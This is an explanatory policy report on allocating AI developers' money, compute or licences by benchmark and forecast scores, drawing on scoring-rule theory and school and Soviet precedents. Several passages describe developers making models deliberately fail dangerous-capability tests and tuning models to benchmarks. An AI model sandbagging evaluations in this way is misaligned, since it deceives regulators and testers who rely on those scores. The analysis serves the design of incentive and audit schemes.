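# Tying AI developers' funding, compute or licences to forecast and evaluation scores

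## What it means to allocate money, compute or licences by score

Score-based allocation means handing out something valuable according to a measured result, rather than in equal shares or by an official's judgement. Governments have long allocated resources to schools, hospitals and universities this way. In artificial intelligence, the companies that build AI models (the developers) would receive public money, computing power or permission to operate based on a score. That score usually comes from an evaluation, which is a test of what a model can do or how it behaves. Many evaluations use a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks and a marking method that let people compare models. Nobody yet knows whether developers would respond to such a scheme by reporting honestly on their models or by making their scores look better.

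Public money comes as grants, prizes or contracts. A ministry might fund the developer whose model scores highest on a set of medical questions. Compute is the computing power, mostly from specialised chips, that developers use to train and run models. A national computing centre might give free chip time to the top-ranked teams. A licence is permission to train, release or sell a model. A regulator might refuse to license a model that completes too many tasks in a hacking test.

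Money and compute come in amounts, so a scheme can give slightly more of either for a slightly better score. A licence is closer to yes or no, so it needs a pass mark, a score at which the reward jumps. One extra point can be worth an entire product to a developer just below the pass mark, but it is worth nothing to a developer far above it. Awarding compute by score also gives the winner of one round the means to score better in the next.

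Money, compute or licences can depend on a result score or a forecast score. A result score measures how well a model performs, such as the share of 500 programming tasks that it solves. A forecast score measures how close a stated estimate came to what happened. The Brier score, a common forecast score, is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), so lower is better. If a developer announces a 70% chance that its next model will solve more than half of those 500 tasks, and the model does, the developer scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09. Had it announced 20%, it would have scored 0.64. A developer can therefore get an excellent forecast score with a mediocre model if it predicted the model's performance accurately.

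A government might allocate money, compute or licences by score for two reasons. The first is to steer AI development toward national priorities. *Benchmarking for Breakthroughs* (2025), from the US think tank IFP, proposes a federal office with a $50 million pilot to commission evaluations on those priorities and host public leaderboards. It quotes the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios as saying that "what we measure is what we get more of". The second reason is safety. The grant-maker Coefficient Giving describes "if-then commitments", under which a developer promises to act, for instance by pausing training, if its model crosses a capability threshold. People who disagree about how fast AI will advance can still agree to the same threshold. In *The AI Eval Political Economy*, Leicht worries that if nothing is done, each alarming test result followed by a routine release will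 make the next one easier to ignore.

### The prize sets the direction of the incentive

A developer has an incentive to overstate what its model can do if high capability earns a grant, and to understate it if dangerous capability is grounds for withholding a licence. Both incentives can apply to the same skill. For example, the ability to find flaws in software would help a developer win a security research grant, but could also lead to the rejection of its application to release the model.

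In August 2026 the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced models, as Stanciuc reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (2026). If permission to release a model came to depend on the result, developers would benefit from a low score.

Commercial motives often push the other way. Leicht points out that frightening results can serve developers as advertising, because a finding that a model can plan, scheme or help with cyberattacks also shows that it is powerful. A company may therefore welcome such a result when raising money but fear it when applying for a licence, and many companies will be doing both. Licensing can also give developers a reason to overstate their scores, if the regulator demands a high mark for safe behaviour such as refusing dangerous requests.

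Lowering a score is also easier than raising it. If the tester keeps the questions secret, a developer cannot make its model solve problems beyond the model's ability, but may be able to make it fail problems it could solve. Coefficient Giving treats how easy this is to do, and to hide, as an open research question.

Forecast scores do not inherently favour high or low claims, and some, called proper scoring rules, give forecasters their best expected score for saying what they believe. This incentive for honesty is limited here because a developer controls the model it is forecasting, and investors and regulators also read its forecasts.

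### What honest reporting would look like

Regulators can't inspect a developer's motives, so a checkable definition of honesty leaves them out. A capability report is honest if an independent tester's result matches the reported figure within its stated uncertainty. Say a developer reports that its model solves 62% of 500 tasks. Chance alone gives that figure a margin of error of about 4 points either way. The report counts as honest if a tester gets 59% but not if the tester gets 45%, even if the developer made an innocent mistake. The stated margin also has to be narrow enough to be useful, or a developer could claim "between 10% and 90%" and almost always be right.

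Reproducing a score also requires reproducing the test conditions. When FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, launched in 2024, no leading model solved more than 2% of the problems. A few months later, OpenAI's o3 model solved 25%. IFP cites the jump as evidence that AI improves at whatever popular evaluations measure. Coefficient Giving also cites it, but notes that OpenAI ran the test itself, had access to the benchmark, and let o3 use far more compute while answering. An outsider with less compute might have found a different score, even though these qualifications don't make the 25% figure false. An honest report therefore has to state the model version, the tools, the number of attempts and the compute behind the score.

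The definition can be met only if outsiders have access to the model. Access for outside testers is already restricted, according to Coefficient Giving, and tighter security will restrict it further. Governments can also limit access. The US government at one point asked developers not to show new models to Britain's AI Security Institute before release, then withdrew the request in October 2026, according to a Telegraph report relayed in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Britain has no statutory right of access to models, which the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists among the gaps in the country's regulation, along with independent verification of safety claims and a power to stop.

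### Four kinds of gaming

Gaming means raising a score (or lowering it, where low scores are rewarded) without the improvement or honesty that the score is meant to reflect. It takes four main forms.

- *Diverting effort to what is measured.* A teacher whose pay depends on test results drops class discussion and drills the tested skills. The AI counterpart is benchmark-specific tuning, or "benchmaxxing": training a model for the format or content of a benchmark.
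- *Choosing who or what is measured.* An employment office that managers judge by placements takes the easiest cases first, and the people who most need help wait. A developer can test twenty versions of a model and submit the luckiest.
- *Altering the record.* Police under pressure to solve a high share of crimes leave a complaint out of the books until they have solved it. A developer can declare the tasks that its model failed to be faulty and strike them from the count.
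- *Shading a forecast.* A builder who expects to need nine weeks quotes twelve, so as to finish early. A developer that gains from beating its own forecast has the same reason to aim low.

The distinction between gaming a test and falsifying its scores is not always clear. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, by the economists Bengt Holmstrom and Paul Milgrom (1991), mentions a South Carolina teacher who in 1989 gave her geography students answers to the state's basic skills tests to improve her own performance rating. The marks misrepresented what the students knew, without anyone needing to change them afterwards.

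Unlike the rest, diverted effort need not involve any dishonesty. A developer can tune a model for a benchmark, report the true score and have an independent tester confirm it, and the score still misleads. This matters for policy because a scheme that ensures scores are reported truthfully could still fail to make them informative.

### Goodhart's law, Campbell's law and jobs with several tasks

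Goodhart's law is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart and comes from monetary policy. *Changing Fortunes of Central Banking* (2018) recounts that in 1970 Goodhart and a colleague, Crockett, asked whether the quantity of money gave early warning of movements in output and prices, and the relationship at first looked quite stable. Goodhart then learned from British experience that a statistical regularity collapses once a government relies on it for control. Most people know the law in a later wording: when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. For AI, this implies that a benchmark may track real ability well only while little depends on it.

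Campbell's law, named after the American psychologist Donald Campbell, is the stronger claim that the more decisions depend on a social indicator, the more people will corrupt it and the more it will distort the activity it is supposed to monitor. In the Chicago of Campbell's day, people trusted the census more than the vote, even though the vote had elaborate safeguards and the census had few. Votes decided jobs, money and power, while census counts had until then decided very little.

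Both laws are warnings about a tendency, but they don't specify how strong it is or when a scheme is worth running anyway. Holmstrom and Milgrom provide a mechanism for the tendency, and from it some conditions for when a scheme is worthwhile.

In their model, an employer pays a worker who divides effort among several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. Pay is a fixed sum plus a rate, α, for each unit of measured performance. Up to a point, the worker will work without a bonus and divide his time however the employer likes. One example is a contractor renovating a house. The employer can measure whether he finishes on time but not his care or courtesy, and a job done with no care is worth nothing. If α is zero, the contractor works the hours he is willing to work without a bonus and divides them sensibly between tasks. If α is positive, each hour spent on care reduces his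 bonus, so he spends none and the job is worthless. The best contract is therefore a flat fee.

That is the extreme case. For a teacher with one measured task (basic skills) and one unmeasured task (higher-order thinking), the best rate of reward is

$$\alpha_1 = \frac{B_1 - B_2\,C_{12}/C_{22}}{1 + r\sigma_1^2\,(C_{11} - C_{12}^2/C_{22})}$$

Here $B_1$ and $B_2$ are the values of a little more effort on the measured and the unmeasured task. $C_{12}$ is how much harder effort on one task makes effort on the other, while $C_{11}$ and $C_{22}$ are how quickly further effort on each task gets harder. The worker's dislike of risk is $r$, and $\sigma_1^2$ is the noise in the measure. The numerator is the value of the measured work minus the value of the work it crowds out. If the tasks compete for effort, the reward should shrink, possibly to zero. If doing one makes the other easier, $C_{12}$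 is negative and the reward should grow.

Noise appears only in the denominator, so a more precise test does not justify a scheme whose numerator is zero, and better benchmarks alone will not settle whether paying by benchmark is wise. That depends on whether chasing the score draws developers away from valuable work that no test captures, such as making a model dependable in unfamiliar situations, or helps them do it. This is an empirical question, and the answer could differ between benchmarks.

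The top line can also be negative, which would call for a charge on measured performance. Withholding a licence because a model shows dangerous capabilities works much like such a charge. But a worker who can lower his measured performance without effort will escape the charge, and Holmstrom and Milgrom use this possibility to construct cases in which the best reward is zero even though the measure is perfectly reliable. A central weakness of licensing by capability score is therefore that developers can easily make a model fail on purpose.

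Their analysis also suggests avoiding the crowding-out problem by putting easily measured and hard-to-measure tasks into separate jobs, with strong incentives only for the easily measured ones. By that logic, a government could pay by score for work that tests measure well and give other teams flat grants for the rest.

### Why a second test is needed

A rise in a rewarded score does not show what caused it. In schools, pupils may have learned more, or teachers may have taught to the test. *Test-Based Accountability and Student Achievement*, a study of American schools, defines test score inflation as gains on high-stakes exams that outpace gains on low-stakes ones. Measuring this inflation requires an audit test, which is a second test of the same ability with no reward attached.

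US states run yearly tests that have consequences for schools, while the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) tests a sample of pupils in every state and has far lower stakes. *Two Watches* (reardon, Ho and Min, 2026), the newest comparison of the two, covers 2009 to 2024. State scores rose faster than NAEP scores by about 0.05 standard deviations every two years (a standard deviation measures how widely pupils' scores spread). The two trends still moved largely together, with a correlation between 0.74 and 0.83.

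Some of that gap may be inflation, but some may be legitimate, because the state tests and NAEP do not cover the same material, and a school that teaches its state's curriculum well should gain more on its state's test. *Teachers’ Responses to High-Stakes Testing and the Validity of Gains* (Koretz and Hamilton, 2003) concludes that simply comparing trends is useful only when the gap is very large. By that standard, a gap of 0.05 is weak evidence of gaming on its own. The paper recommends a harder method, which is to find which particular skills improved and check those against the conclusions people draw from the score.

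Audit tests are also noisy. reardon and colleagues put the reliability of a two-year NAEP trend at 0.45, which means more than half of the variation between observed trends is sampling error. A regulator who punished one state or one developer over a single gap of ordinary size would often be punishing it for bad luck.

For AI models, the natural audit test is a set of tasks that developers have never seen. Coefficient Giving asks benchmark builders to keep such a private set and measure the difference between scores on the public and private tasks, which helps detect tuning to the public ones. Having an outsider rerun the original benchmark is a separate check for false reports. Where developers gain from low scores, an audit test would look for the missing ability elsewhere. For example, a model might fail the official hacking test but find software flaws in ordinary use. The audit test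 will miss the ability if a weakness trained into a model for one evaluation carries over to others. Coefficient Giving lists whether this happens as an unanswered question.

### Where evidence about AI developers can come from

Theory can show which rewards make honesty a developer's best strategy, given assumptions about what developers want and control, but not whether real developers fit those assumptions. Controlled experiments with forecasters, teachers and auditors give more direct evidence of how people respond to rewards, and random assignment lets researchers attribute a change in behaviour to the reward itself. But the stakes in these experiments are tiny compared with the value of a leading AI model, and most of the subjects are individuals, whereas a developer is a company with lawyers and investors.

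Schools, hospitals and universities have had money and penalties tied to their scores for decades, and some have also had separate audit tests to check those scores. They are the best guide to which kinds of gaming appear and how large they grow, but a poor guide to how quickly this happens. A developer can retrain a model quickly, or test many versions and report only the best score, and a school can do neither with its pupils. Organisations that regulators hold to their own forecasts are the nearest precedent for forecast scores, although few of them control the outcome as fully as a developer controls its model.

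Commercial benchmarks involve the relevant companies and tests, but developers use them to compete for customers and investment, which almost always favours high scores. They can therefore reveal much about overstatement but very little about understatement. South Korea and China have begun to allocate compute or grant permission based on AI test scores. Those programmes are the most direct evidence available, but they are too new to have much of a record.

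## What theory says about rewarding honest forecasts

Proper scoring rules, which date back to at least 1950, make honest reporting the best strategy only for forecasters who care only about their expected score and can't affect the outcome. AI developers meet neither condition. Later work in economics and computer science shows how a forecaster's best report changes when either condition fails, and sometimes how to restore the incentive to be honest.

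### Scores that make honesty the best report

The problem first came up in weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, warned that forecasters could end up "playing the system" because it is often easier to work out which forecast will score well than to predict the weather. He proposed what is now called the Brier score for forecasts stated as probabilities.

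Suppose a developer believes that its next model has a 0.6 chance of reaching some level on an evaluation, such as solving half of the tasks. Call the developer's belief $p$ and the probability it reports $q$. The Brier score will be $(1-q)^2$ if the model reaches the level and $q^2$ if it doesn't, so the developer expects a score of

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The report does not affect the last term, $p(1-p)$. The term before it, $(q-p)^2$, is zero when $q = p$ and positive otherwise. Lower scores are better, so honesty is the best policy. If the developer reports 0.6, it expects a score of 0.24. If it reports 0.9, it expects 0.24 + 0.09 = 0.33. (Brier's own version adds the squared gaps for both outcomes, which doubles these numbers and leaves the incentive the same.)

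Many reasonable-looking scores lack this property. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) gives the example of paying a forecaster the probability she assigned to the outcome that occurred. Under that rule, the developer's expected payment for reporting q would be 0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q, which is highest at q = 1. The developer would therefore report certainty about something it considers only 60% likely.

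The other well-known proper score is the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, so higher is better. The developer expects −0.67 if it reports 0.6 and −0.98 if it reports 0.9 (with natural logarithms). The two scores differ most in how they treat extreme mistakes. A forecaster who reports 100% and is wrong gets the worst possible Brier score, 1, but a logarithmic score of minus infinity. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025), the forecasting site Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and its competitor Metaculus uses the logarithmic score.

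*Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) describes all of the infinitely many proper scores, building on a 1971 paper by the statistician Leonard Savage. An honest forecaster's expected reward can be plotted as a curve against their belief. A forecaster who instead reports q earns, on average, the height at their true belief of the straight line that touches the curve at q. If the curve bends upwards everywhere, that line lies below it except at q, so any dishonest report lowers the expected reward. Any curve that bends upwards gives a proper score, and every proper score comes from such a curve.

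However, the penalty for a small lie is very small. Under the Brier score, a developer that misstates its belief by 0.2 worsens its expected score by 0.04, and one that misstates it by 0.05 worsens it by 0.0025. Even a weak reason to misstate a forecast slightly can therefore outweigh the penalty.

The proof also assumes that a gain and an equal loss cancel out for the developer. A cautious developer prefers a narrower range of possible payments, and can get one by moving its report towards 0.5. Suppose it is paid 1 minus the Brier score, and its satisfaction grows with the square root of the payment. If it believes the probability is 0.6, its best report is about 0.58. A government can remove this distortion by paying through a lottery, in which the developer's chance of winning a fixed prize is 1 minus the Brier score. Whatever its attitude to risk, the developer wants that chance to be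 as high as possible.

### Pass marks and adjustments for difficulty

Suppose the government grants a licence to developers whose Brier score is 0.05 or lower, and uses only this one question. The honest developer can't pass, because its report of 0.6 scores 0.16 if the model reaches the level and 0.36 if it doesn't. If it reports 0.8 instead, it scores 0.04 when the model reaches the level, so it passes with probability 0.6. Any report above about 0.78 does equally well, so the government can no longer distinguish a developer that is 60% confident from one that is 95% confident.

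Using more questions weakens this incentive. With ten independent questions like this one, a developer that reports 0.8 on each passes only if all ten events happen, which has a probability of 0.6%. But the honest developer still cannot pass. For several pass marks, the table compares a developer's honest reports of 0.6 with another probability it could report on every question.

| Pass mark | Questions | Chance of passing if honest | Chance with another report |
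|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 0% | 60% (reporting 0.8) |
| 0.05 | 10 | 0% | 0.6% (reporting 0.8) |
| 0.20 | 20 | 5% | 13% (reporting 0.7) |
| 0.20 | 100 | almost 0% | 0.5% (reporting 0.7) |
| 0.25 | 20 | 76% | 100% (reporting 0.5) |
| 0.25 | 100 | 87% | 100% (reporting 0.5) |

A strict pass mark makes developers exaggerate, because they can pass only with a lucky run, while a lenient one makes them hedge. A forecast of 50% scores exactly 0.25 whatever happens, so a pass mark of 0.25 lets through a developer that gives that forecast every time and reveals nothing. Asking more questions reduces the gain from dishonesty in both cases, mostly because the honest developer's result becomes easier to predict. It helps least when developers are close to the pass mark.

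Developers would also answer questions of different difficulty, since each forecasts its own models. An honest developer expects a score of about 0.05 when it is 95% sure and 0.24 when it is 60% sure. If two developers' scores differ for this reason, the gap is not evidence that either is better at forecasting. Gneiting and Raftery warn that scores are directly comparable only when they cover the same set of situations.

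Weather forecasters adjust for difficulty with a "skill score", which measures how much a forecast improves on a simple reference such as the historical average. Gneiting and Raftery point out that skill scores are generally improper. Suppose past models reached the level 20% of the time, and the regulator divides the developer's Brier score by the score for a forecast of 0.2. That reference scores 0.64 if the model reaches the level and 0.04 if it doesn't, so the developer's error counts sixteen times as much if the model falls short. A developer that believes the probability is 0.6 then gets its best expected score by reporting about 0.09. Gneiting and Raftery cite a 1973 analysis by the meteorologist Allan Murphy, which found that the benefit of such hedging becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows. A developer that releases two or three major models a year may never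 make enough forecasts for that to happen.

### When the forecast itself is worth something

Suppose that a high forecast attracts investors and customers, so that the developer gains $b$ for each unit of probability it reports. Announcing 1 is then worth $b$ more to it than announcing 0. If it also pays a penalty of $k$ times its Brier score, it chooses $q$ to maximise

$$bq - k\left[(q-p)^2 + p(1-p)\right]$$

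The best report is

$$q = p + \frac{b}{2k}$$

With k = 100 and b = 40, the developer reports 0.8 when it believes 0.6. Exaggerating adds 4 to its expected penalty and brings in an extra 8 from its audience. The government can shrink this distortion by increasing $k$ but can't eliminate it, because a very small exaggeration adds almost nothing to the expected penalty and still earns something from the audience.

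That could require enormous penalties. If the difference between announcing 0 and announcing 1 is worth $40 million to a developer, keeping its exaggeration to one percentage point requires k = $2 billion. An honest developer that believes the probability is 0.6 would expect to pay $480 million. The government could refund that amount as a fixed payment without changing the incentive, but the developer would still face a very large gamble.

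A regulator that knew $b$ could subtract the distortion from the announcement to recover the belief (0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6). In practice $b$ is private, differs between developers and can change sign when a developer switches from raising money to applying for a licence. So an announcement of 0.6 could come from a belief of 0.4 or 0.8.

Concern for reputation can bias forecasts in yet another direction. *The Strategy of Professional Forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2004) models forecasters who want the market to think them well informed. If the market takes forecasts at face value, these forecasters shade theirs towards what everyone already expected.

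### Contests with one winner

A government with a single large grant might give it to whoever forecasts best. A developer would then win by having a smaller error than its rivals, however large that error was. Suppose the developer thinks its model has a 0.6 probability of reaching the level, and a rival forecasts 0.7 for the same model. If the developer honestly reports 0.6, it wins only if the model misses the level, which it thinks has a probability of 0.4. Reporting 0.71 instead would let it win whenever the model reaches the level, raising its estimated chance of winning to 0.6.

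*Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* (Lichtendahl and Winkler, 2007) analyses forecasters who care about both their score and their rank. These forecasters typically exaggerate their probabilities towards 0 or 1, which can make well-calibrated forecasters look overconfident. A decision maker who understands the exaggeration can correct for it, at least in the paper's model.

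Real contestants think this way. The data scientist Andrew Landgraf won a 2017 competition to predict American college basketball games on Kaggle, a site for machine-learning contests. He explained that he had modelled his competitors' likely submissions as well as the games, then searched for the entry most likely to finish in the top five. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, quote him as evidence that the problem occurs in practice. They also point out that outguessing rivals takes effort away from forecasting.

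*Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2025) proves that having many questions in a contest does not always bring forecasters back to near-honesty, contrary to a common assumption. In its counterexample, one forecaster knows the true probability of every event and the rest know nothing and say 0.5. If the true probabilities are all 0.9 and there are at least 32 events, the expert does better by reporting 0.7 than by reporting anything very close to 0.9, as long as the others stay near 0.5. The expert is so far ahead that limiting the effect of bad luck matters more than improving their average score. Weaker forecasters have the opposite incentive and gamble on extreme reports.

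Monroe and colleagues also find that two forecasters of similar skill, each unsure what the other will report, will both be approximately honest. They conjecture that the best forecaster usually still wins even when forecasters distort their reports. If so, a contest could be a decent way to choose who receives compute, even if its forecasts are a poor guide to what AI models will be able to do.

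#### Replacing the winner with a lottery

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest with a fixed rule for choosing the winner can always make honesty strictly the best strategy. Their repair is to draw the winner at random, with better forecasters getting better odds. Among $n$ forecasters, forecaster $i$ wins with probability

$$f_i = \frac{1}{n} + \frac{1}{n}\left(R_i - \bar{R}_{-i}\right)$$

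Here $R_i$ is the forecaster's own proper score, scaled from 0 to 1 with higher being better (such as 1 minus the Brier score), and $\bar{R}_{-i}$ is the average score of the others. Everyone starts with an equal chance and gains or loses from there. The forecaster can't influence the others' scores, so the best way to raise $f_i$ is to maximise the expected value of $R_i$ by forecasting honestly.

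The chances of winning differ only slightly, though. Against the rival who reports 0.7, the honest developer has a 50.5% chance of winning, and the developer that reports 0.71 has a 49.9% chance. With ten forecasters, nobody's chance can exceed 20%, however good they are. Witkowski and colleagues show that, for a single question and two forecasters, under mild conditions, no other contest that rewards honest reporting is better at picking the more accurate forecaster.

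With many questions, a government can run a separate lottery for each and give the prize to whoever wins the most. As the number of independent questions grows, the best forecaster's chance of winning approaches 1. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) compares how many questions are needed with these lotteries and with a contest that the top score wins. If forecasters are honest, the number needed in the top-score contest grows with log n, where n is the number of contestants. The number known to be enough for the lotteries grows with n² log n. Going from 5 contestants to 50 multiplies the first number by about 2.4 and the second by about 240.

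Another problem is that questions about the same model are not independent. A model that turns out better than expected will probably beat expectations on mathematics, programming and science questions alike, so fifty forecasts about it may contain little more information than a handful. Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest can reliably find the best forecaster if the questions are effectively copies of each other.

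Unlike a single prize, money and compute can be divided. The $f_i$ add up to 1, so a government could use them as shares of a compute budget instead of holding a lottery. Developers that value compute in proportion to its amount would still have an incentive to forecast honestly. But good and mediocre forecasters would get nearly equal shares, and this method can't work for a licence.

### Forecasters who can change the outcome

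A proper score can reward a developer for making its own model fail, because a developer, unlike a weather forecaster, can influence the outcome it forecasts. Suppose k = 100 and the developer believes its model has a 0.6 chance of reaching the level. If it reports 0.6 honestly, its expected penalty is 24. If it forecasts 0 and then makes sure the model misses the level, it pays no penalty. If reaching the level is worth $v$ to the developer, honesty has an expected value of $0.6v - 24$ and deliberate failure is worth 0, so the developer prefers to fail whenever $v$ is below 40.

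This conflicts with the remedy for outside benefits, because raising $k$ makes exaggeration more expensive but also makes a guaranteed outcome more valuable. With the $2 billion penalty from the earlier example, deliberate failure would pay unless success were worth more than $800 million. A regulator therefore can't just keep raising the stakes until developers are honest.

A forecast may also affect the outcome it predicts. A high forecast, for example, might attract engineers and investment that make success more likely. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) study such "performative" forecasts in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*. They call a forecast honest if it matches the forecaster's belief after taking into account the effect of making it. They prove that, for almost all smooth relationships between forecasts and outcomes, the honest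 forecast does not have the best expected score.

To see why, suppose that announcing 0.6 leaves the chance of success at 0.6, and that each extra point of reported probability raises the true chance by $s$ points. Under the Brier score, the best report satisfies

$$q - \text{true chance} = s\left(q - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

If s = 0.4, the developer reports 0.8 and the true chance rises to only 0.68. The report is too high by 0.12, but the developer's expected score improves from 0.24 to 0.232, because an outcome with a chance of 0.68 is easier to predict than one with a chance of 0.6.

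An honest forecaster can also influence the outcome by choosing among forecasts that would each prove correct. Oesterheld and colleagues imagine a newspaper that publishes the probability of a bank run, which its readers then use to decide whether to withdraw their money. In their example, forecasts of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 would each be correct once readers had reacted. The expected Brier scores are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.09, where lower is better, so a forecaster who cares about the score will avoid 0.6 and may well publish 0.9, which makes a bank run likely.

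For questions with two possible outcomes, some scores can keep the forecaster's best report as close to honest as the designer likes, provided that the forecaster's influence over the outcome has a known limit. But the stakes then have to vary enormously with the probability. An error near two-thirds might cost the forecaster millions of dollars, while the same error near one-half costs cents. With three or more outcomes, no score can do this, and some error proportional to the forecaster's influence will remain. In 948 simulated cases with five outcomes, the gap between the best report and the true probabilities averaged 0.10 (measured as the straight-line distance between the two sets of probabilities). These were toy settings with randomly generated influence, so the number is only a rough guide.

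Another approach is to spread the forecasting among people with little influence. In the same paper's model of a prediction market, where traders bet on the outcome, prices end up close to honest forecasts if each trader is small. A government could use such a market to gather outsiders' forecasts of an AI model, but it would lose the inside knowledge that was the reason for asking the developer.

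### Forecasts that decide what anyone observes

One way to deal with performative forecasts is to ask what would happen if the government funds a project and what would happen if it doesn't. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) explains that this removes the forecast's influence on the outcome it predicts, but lets the forecaster steer the funding decision.

Chen, Kash and colleagues, in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, give the example of a manager choosing between two software developers, A and B. The current forecasts are a 60% chance that A would finish on time and an 80% chance that B would. An expert, whom the manager pays for improving the forecasts, agrees with the figure for B but believes A's chance is 70%. If the expert is honest, the manager hires B. Nobody learns whether A would have finished on time, so the expert earns nothing for the better forecast of A. If the expert instead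 lies to bring B's figure below 70%, the manager hires A and pays the expert for the better forecast of A, with no penalty for the lie about B because nobody can check it.

In 2010 the computer scientists Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm formalised this problem and showed that no score makes honesty the best strategy in such a market if the decision maker always picks the option that looks best. A single expert is easier to handle, because a score can encourage them to name the best option by giving them a stake in the success of the one chosen.

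Chen and colleagues prove that full honesty in such a market requires the decision maker to take every available option with some probability, including those that look worst. They then divide each score by the probability that the decision maker gave to the option it took. If the manager hires the apparently worse candidate 5% of the time, scores in those cases count twenty times as much, and the expert no longer gains by steering the choice. At 1%, they count a hundred times as much. The less often the decision maker is willing to choose an option that looks worse, the larger the payment it may have to make.

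This is awkward but possible for compute grants, because a government could give a small part of its compute to randomly chosen projects and learn from the results. For licences it could be unacceptable, since a regulator would have to allow the release of some models that their developers had forecast to be dangerous. The difficulty applies to forecasts of the harm a model would do after release, but not to forecasts of evaluation results, because a tester can run the evaluation whether or not the regulator later grants the licence.

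### Weitzman's bonus scheme for Soviet enterprises

Soviet planners had a problem with factory managers similar to the one AI developers pose. A manager knew far more than the planners about what the factory could produce. Managers earned a bonus for beating the target, so they argued for a low one. A reform that began in 1971 let managers choose their own targets but made the bonus depend on the choice. Weitzman (1976), in *The new Soviet incentive model*, worked out what a manager should do under this scheme.

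The planners first set a tentative target, a tentative bonus and the rates α, β and γ. The enterprise then picks its own target. The planned bonus rises by β for each unit the enterprise's target is above the tentative one, and falls by β for each unit it is below. After production, the enterprise receives α for each unit produced above its chosen target and loses γ for each unit below it. The scheme requires α < β < γ.

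An enterprise that knows exactly what it can produce should announce that amount. If it announces one unit too few, it earns α on that unit instead of β. If it announces one unit too many, it gains β but loses γ.

With uncertainty, consider raising the target by one unit. This gains the enterprise β − α if output ends up above the target and costs it γ − β if output falls short. The enterprise should keep raising the target until the two balance, which happens when the probability of falling short is

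$$\frac{\beta - \alpha}{\gamma - \alpha}$$

With rates of 1, 2 and 5, this is (2 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.25, so the enterprise announces its 25th percentile, an amount it expects to reach three times out of four.

The same scheme could reward an AI developer for tasks solved. Suppose the developer thinks its model is equally likely to solve any number of tasks between 200 and 400. Its best target is 250, which brings an expected bonus of 525, compared with 500 for a target of either 200 or 300. These figures leave out the tentative amounts, which don't depend on the target the developer chooses. Unlike the Brier score, the scheme also rewards the developer for solving more tasks, so the developer has no reason to sabotage its model to make the forecast accurate.

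The planners can choose which percentile the enterprise announces by setting the rates. If α is as far below β as γ is above it, the enterprise announces its median. Weitzman recommends setting β in proportion to the value of a unit promised in advance, α to the value of an unexpected extra unit, and γ to the cost of an unexpected shortfall. He saw no evidence that Soviet planners had seriously analysed how to set the rates, beyond a guideline that α should be at least 30% below β and γ at least 30% above it.

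Cautious enterprises announce less than the formula implies, and planners who don't know how cautious an enterprise is can't tell by how much. If an enterprise can make up a shortfall through extra effort for less than γ per unit, it will, and the cost of that effort replaces γ in the formula. Replacing a γ of 5 with a cost of 3 raises the announced target from the 25th percentile to the median of what the enterprise would have produced without extra effort. Weitzman counts this as a benefit, because planners can rely on the target. For a developer, the cheapest way to make up a shortfall may be benchmark-specific tuning. It would then announce an ambitious target, tune the model until it met the target, and appear both capable and honest.

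### When the planner acts on the answer

Weitzman's result holds when the enterprise cares only about this year's bonus. Planners, however, wanted to know what enterprises could produce so that they could decide who should get what. Suppose that each unit of announced target also brings the enterprise resources worth $r$. Raising the target by a unit now gains β + r where it used to gain β, and the percentile becomes

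$$\frac{\beta + r - \alpha}{\gamma - \alpha}$$

With the same rates of 1, 2 and 5, an $r$ of 1 moves the announcement from the 25th percentile to the median, and an $r$ of 2 moves it to the 75th. If $r$ is greater than 3, the enterprise gains from every extra unit it promises, however unrealistic. Here the government itself provides the side benefit. A government that gives more compute to developers with higher forecasts would create the same incentive, and the extra compute would also change the results they were forecasting.

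The opposite problem arises when planners use today's performance to set tomorrow's target. Economists call this the ratchet effect. Good results lead to tougher terms, which are rarely relaxed later. Suppose planners raise next year's tentative target by half of any output above this year's chosen target and leave the tentative bonus unchanged. With an α of 1 and a β of 2, an extra unit of output adds 1 to the enterprise's bonus this year and takes 1 off next year's. If the higher target stays in place for a second year, the enterprise ends up worse off than if it had not produced the extra unit. An enterprise that expects this will hold back output, and may also announce a low target if it thinks planners will base later targets on the one it announces.

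The 1971 reform reduced the ratchet effect by fixing the terms for five years at a time, but Weitzman acknowledges that the reform did not remove the effect, and his formal analysis leaves it out. He also notes that Soviet authorities had sometimes adjusted earlier schemes after the fact to even out bonuses between enterprises. If managers expect planners to take back large bonuses, their incentives no longer match the published rates. He calls the scheme a clever innovation but reserves judgement until there is evidence of how it works in practice.

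Proper scores have the same weakness when forecasts are repeated. *The Strategy of Experts for Repeated Predictions* (2017) describes them as encouraging honesty only "myopically", meaning for a forecaster who ignores how today's report affects later opportunities. AI developers would face this problem every time they released a model. If this year's result becomes next year's minimum for a compute grant, a developer may hold back some of its improvement. If a high score on a hacking evaluation leads a regulator to tighten its limits, developers have a reason to keep the next score low.

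### The conditions for honesty

Together, these results imply that honest forecasting is a developer's best strategy only under the following conditions.

1. The reward rises steadily with a proper score. A pass mark, a prize for the top rank or a careless adjustment for difficulty breaks this condition.
2. The developer understands the score and weighs gains and losses in proportion to their size, or the government pays in a way that makes its attitude to risk irrelevant.
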